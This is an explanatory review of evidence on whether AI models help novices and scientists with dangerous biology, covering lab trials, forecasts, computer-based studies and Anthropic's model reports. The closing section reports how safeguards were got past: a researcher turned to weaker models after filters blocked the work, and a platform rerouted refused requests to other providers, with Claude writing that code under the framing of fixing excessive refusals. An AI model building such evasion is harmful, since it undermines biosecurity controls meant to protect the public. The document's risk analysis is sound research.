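| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
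| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with AI did slightly better at four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the people with AI completed the step. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

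The trial found no clear benefit, but it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI doubled the odds of success (from about 7% to 12% of people), and a 73% chance if AI tripled them (to about 17%).

On these figures, a null result is about 95% likely if AI makes no difference and 27% likely if AI triples the odds of success. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally probable before the trial would now put the probability of no difference at about 78%. If the alternative is that AI doubles the odds, that probability rises only to about 60%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. The actual result is a little more reassuring than this, because slightly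 fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

The trial also doesn't show that the work is beyond novices. Five people did it in eight weeks with only the internet for guidance. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, and had no reason to hide what they were doing, so the 6.6% success rate is a poor estimate of how often a novice would succeed at something harmful.

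The AI models' unreliability explains part of the result. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, so although people with AI ordered their materials sooner, they chose the right ones about as often as everyone else. A laboratory service told them within a day whether the DNA they had assembled was correct, but a beginner who learns that it is wrong still doesn't know which piece of advice was mistaken. The people with AI found it less helpful by week eight than in week two, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

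### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with what happened:

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 16% | 8% |
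| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, so they mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. This should lower our confidence in experts who conclude from a model's answers that it would make a novice dangerous.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

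The success rate with AI was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted, yet the estimated risk fell by only a third. The drop may have been small partly because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices with chatbots. Forecasters may also have thought that the most dangerous people already have training.

The forecasters did think novices' skills were relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. But they didn't expect results like that soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

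### Much better answers on a computer

Studies done entirely on a computer find much larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% with only the internet, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

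Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did even better, which suggests the novices weren't using them well. Both groups were overconfident. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they scored only about 45% on average, which is a serious problem for anyone planning to act on the answers.

The main models in this study were much the same as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results comes mostly from the tasks and how people worked on them.

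In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar pattern among people with far more training. It asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete plan for a demanding piece of virology within 16 hours. Twelve who used the model with its safeguards removed earned 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for six who had only the internet.

None of the plans was fully viable. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would have made the work fail. The plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, and the best had two. Anthropic adds that there would be a large gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out.

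### How AI can help on paper and not in the laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of this research by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that AI's benefits so far are mainly in digital work. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. A gain of 4.16 in one study and 1.42 in another therefore doesn't mean that moving to the laboratory removes two-thirds of the benefit. Several differences between the studies can explain both results.

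One difference is that the computer problems left more room for improvement than growing cells in the laboratory did. Without AI, novices got only about 5% of the computer problems right, so their accuracy could in principle have risen twentyfold. But 55% of people in the laboratory learned to grow cells without AI, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the gain would have been only 1.8-fold.

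Time probably matters too. AI is good at finding and combining published information, but someone with eight weeks and YouTube can find a lot of it without AI. In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everybody the key scientific paper, and AI brought no benefit (the average score was 0.53 with it and 0.58 without). They think the paper already provided much of the help that AI would have given, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.

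The harder laboratory tasks left more room for AI to help, but they also required manual skill. Suppose AI raises the chance that a beginner settles on a workable method from 40% to 60%, and 15% of beginners with a workable method can carry it out. The success rate would then rise from 6% to 9%, a relative increase of 50% that a trial the size of Active Site's would usually miss.

Finally, partial credit hides the effect of a long chain. A plan that earns 64% of the points sounds much better than one that earns 37%, but one critical error is enough to ruin either. If each of Anthropic's 18 critical errors were equally likely and independent of the rest, we could estimate how often a plan would avoid all of them:

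| Average number of critical errors | Chance of avoiding all 18 |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (biologists using the older model Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (biologists using Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (where Anthropic would consider the result notable) | 15% |

On these assumptions, the newer model made a workable plan about 27 times as likely, yet we should still expect a dozen people to produce none. The real errors surely aren't independent, so the exact figures don't matter much. But as with long intrusions, we can't tell from complete failure whether a model is far from useful or only two or three improvements away. The partial scores are better evidence of this, and they were rising.

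### Models released since the trial

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote for METR that four new leading models came out while it was under way. He would like such trials to happen about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding people who can run one a bigger obstacle than the money.

How long the null result stays reassuring depends on why the novices failed. Better advice won't help them much if they lacked manual skill, but newer models could remove the obstacle if the advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 recommended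 the correct ones.

This makes the trial weaker evidence about current models, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because a model that answers last year's questions correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but nobody seems to have published a version with 2026 models.

Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people trust inexperience too much as a safeguard and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support them. Growing cells is supposed to require know-how learned from a teacher, yet more than half of the novices taught themselves to do it without AI. But fewer than one in five managed either of the other core tasks, with or without AI.

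Agents still make poor decisions about experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories and asked agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

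That last result suggests that this unreliability protects us more from beginners working alone, who wouldn't know what hint to give, than from trained biologists, who often would.

### Trained people and teams

No published laboratory trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI. Chan and colleagues mention an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but they report no comparison with similar researchers who lacked it. Righetti explains that such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and work with potentially dangerous uses needs closer supervision.

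This gap is important because the novices in Active Site's trial struggled with the things that training provides. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices for this reason, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with problems.

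In Anthropic's tests with more than a dozen experts, the median expert thought Mythos Preview saved meaningful time, and two compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. But it also tended to overcomplicate plans and build on bad ideas without questioning them. One expert reported that it had suggested technical solutions that "would actually guarantee failure", though specialists can often catch such mistakes.

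In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about its next model, Mythos 5, which it thinks "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. The company still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, that conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic is therefore also inferring low risk from unreliability. Its inference is far better supported than one based on productivity figures, because experts tested the model on the dangerous task itself, but it will no longer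 hold once a model stops failing in these ways.

A team can also make up for weaknesses that would stop one person. Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors mainly gain information and remain limited by their own skills, while organised groups can divide the work among people with different skills. They expect states to gain less in relative terms because states can already do so much, but a modest gain may matter more for a state. A small proportional increase in a high chance of success can add more danger than a large proportional increase in a tiny one.

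Machines can replace some manual skill for those who can afford them. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly. A well-equipped group could therefore avoid some of the physical obstacles that Active Site's novices faced, but a robot would not help someone without a laboratory.

A state programme may not need many scientists who are willing to do harm. Anthropic points out that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. So the rarity of biologists willing to kill is more reassuring about individuals and small groups than about governments.

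### Small chances spread over many people

Even for lone novices, a trial of 153 people can't measure the probabilities that matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 untrained people a year made a serious attempt at a biological attack, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year would be about 2%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, the trial's estimate, it would be about 2.8%.

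Detecting a difference that small in an experiment would take roughly a million people in each group, so we have to infer it from tasks easier than the real one, as Active Site did, and assume that AI helps about as much with the hard parts. It could help less with them because they depend more on skill and equipment, or more because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are partly problems of information and planning.

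AI might also change how many people try. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI were more likely to start tasks and got further before they stopped. If AI also doubled the number of serious attempts in the example, the chance of at least one success would be about 5.5%. But an easier start could just mean that more people fail later, after buying equipment and giving the police a chance to notice them.

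We have no good estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack. If the number is close to zero, even a large uplift for novices adds little risk.

### What scientists used Claude for

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological work that could support weapons development. Everyone involved was a working scientist in a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and several belonged to state-supported programmes. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm, and much of the work could equally lead to medicines or vaccines.

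The amount of help Claude gave varied a lot. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks about experiments on a virus. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones, which the company thinks provided mostly clerical help with data, ideas and study design. In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Two other scientists used Claude in computer-based research on toxins. Anthropic's filters allowed most of this because they target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the research had plausible medical uses.

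In the remaining case, a platform that served dozens of life scientists got around refusals by sending the requests that Claude would reject to other companies' models. Its developer had Claude write much of the code for this, presenting it as a fix for excessive refusals. Novices may also find safeguards easy to avoid. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards, although the models they used came out in 2025 or earlier.

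Anthropic selected these cases, as it did the hacking cases in the same report, but it also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic takes its cases as evidence that scientists in these programmes want its models enough to evade its controls, not as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats".

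The Active Site trial, in which AI failed to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, is very weak evidence about how much Claude helped the scientists in the five cases. Those scientists already had training, and some had laboratories and biological samples. They used Claude to read, plan, analyse and write, which is the kind of work where the computer studies found the largest gains.
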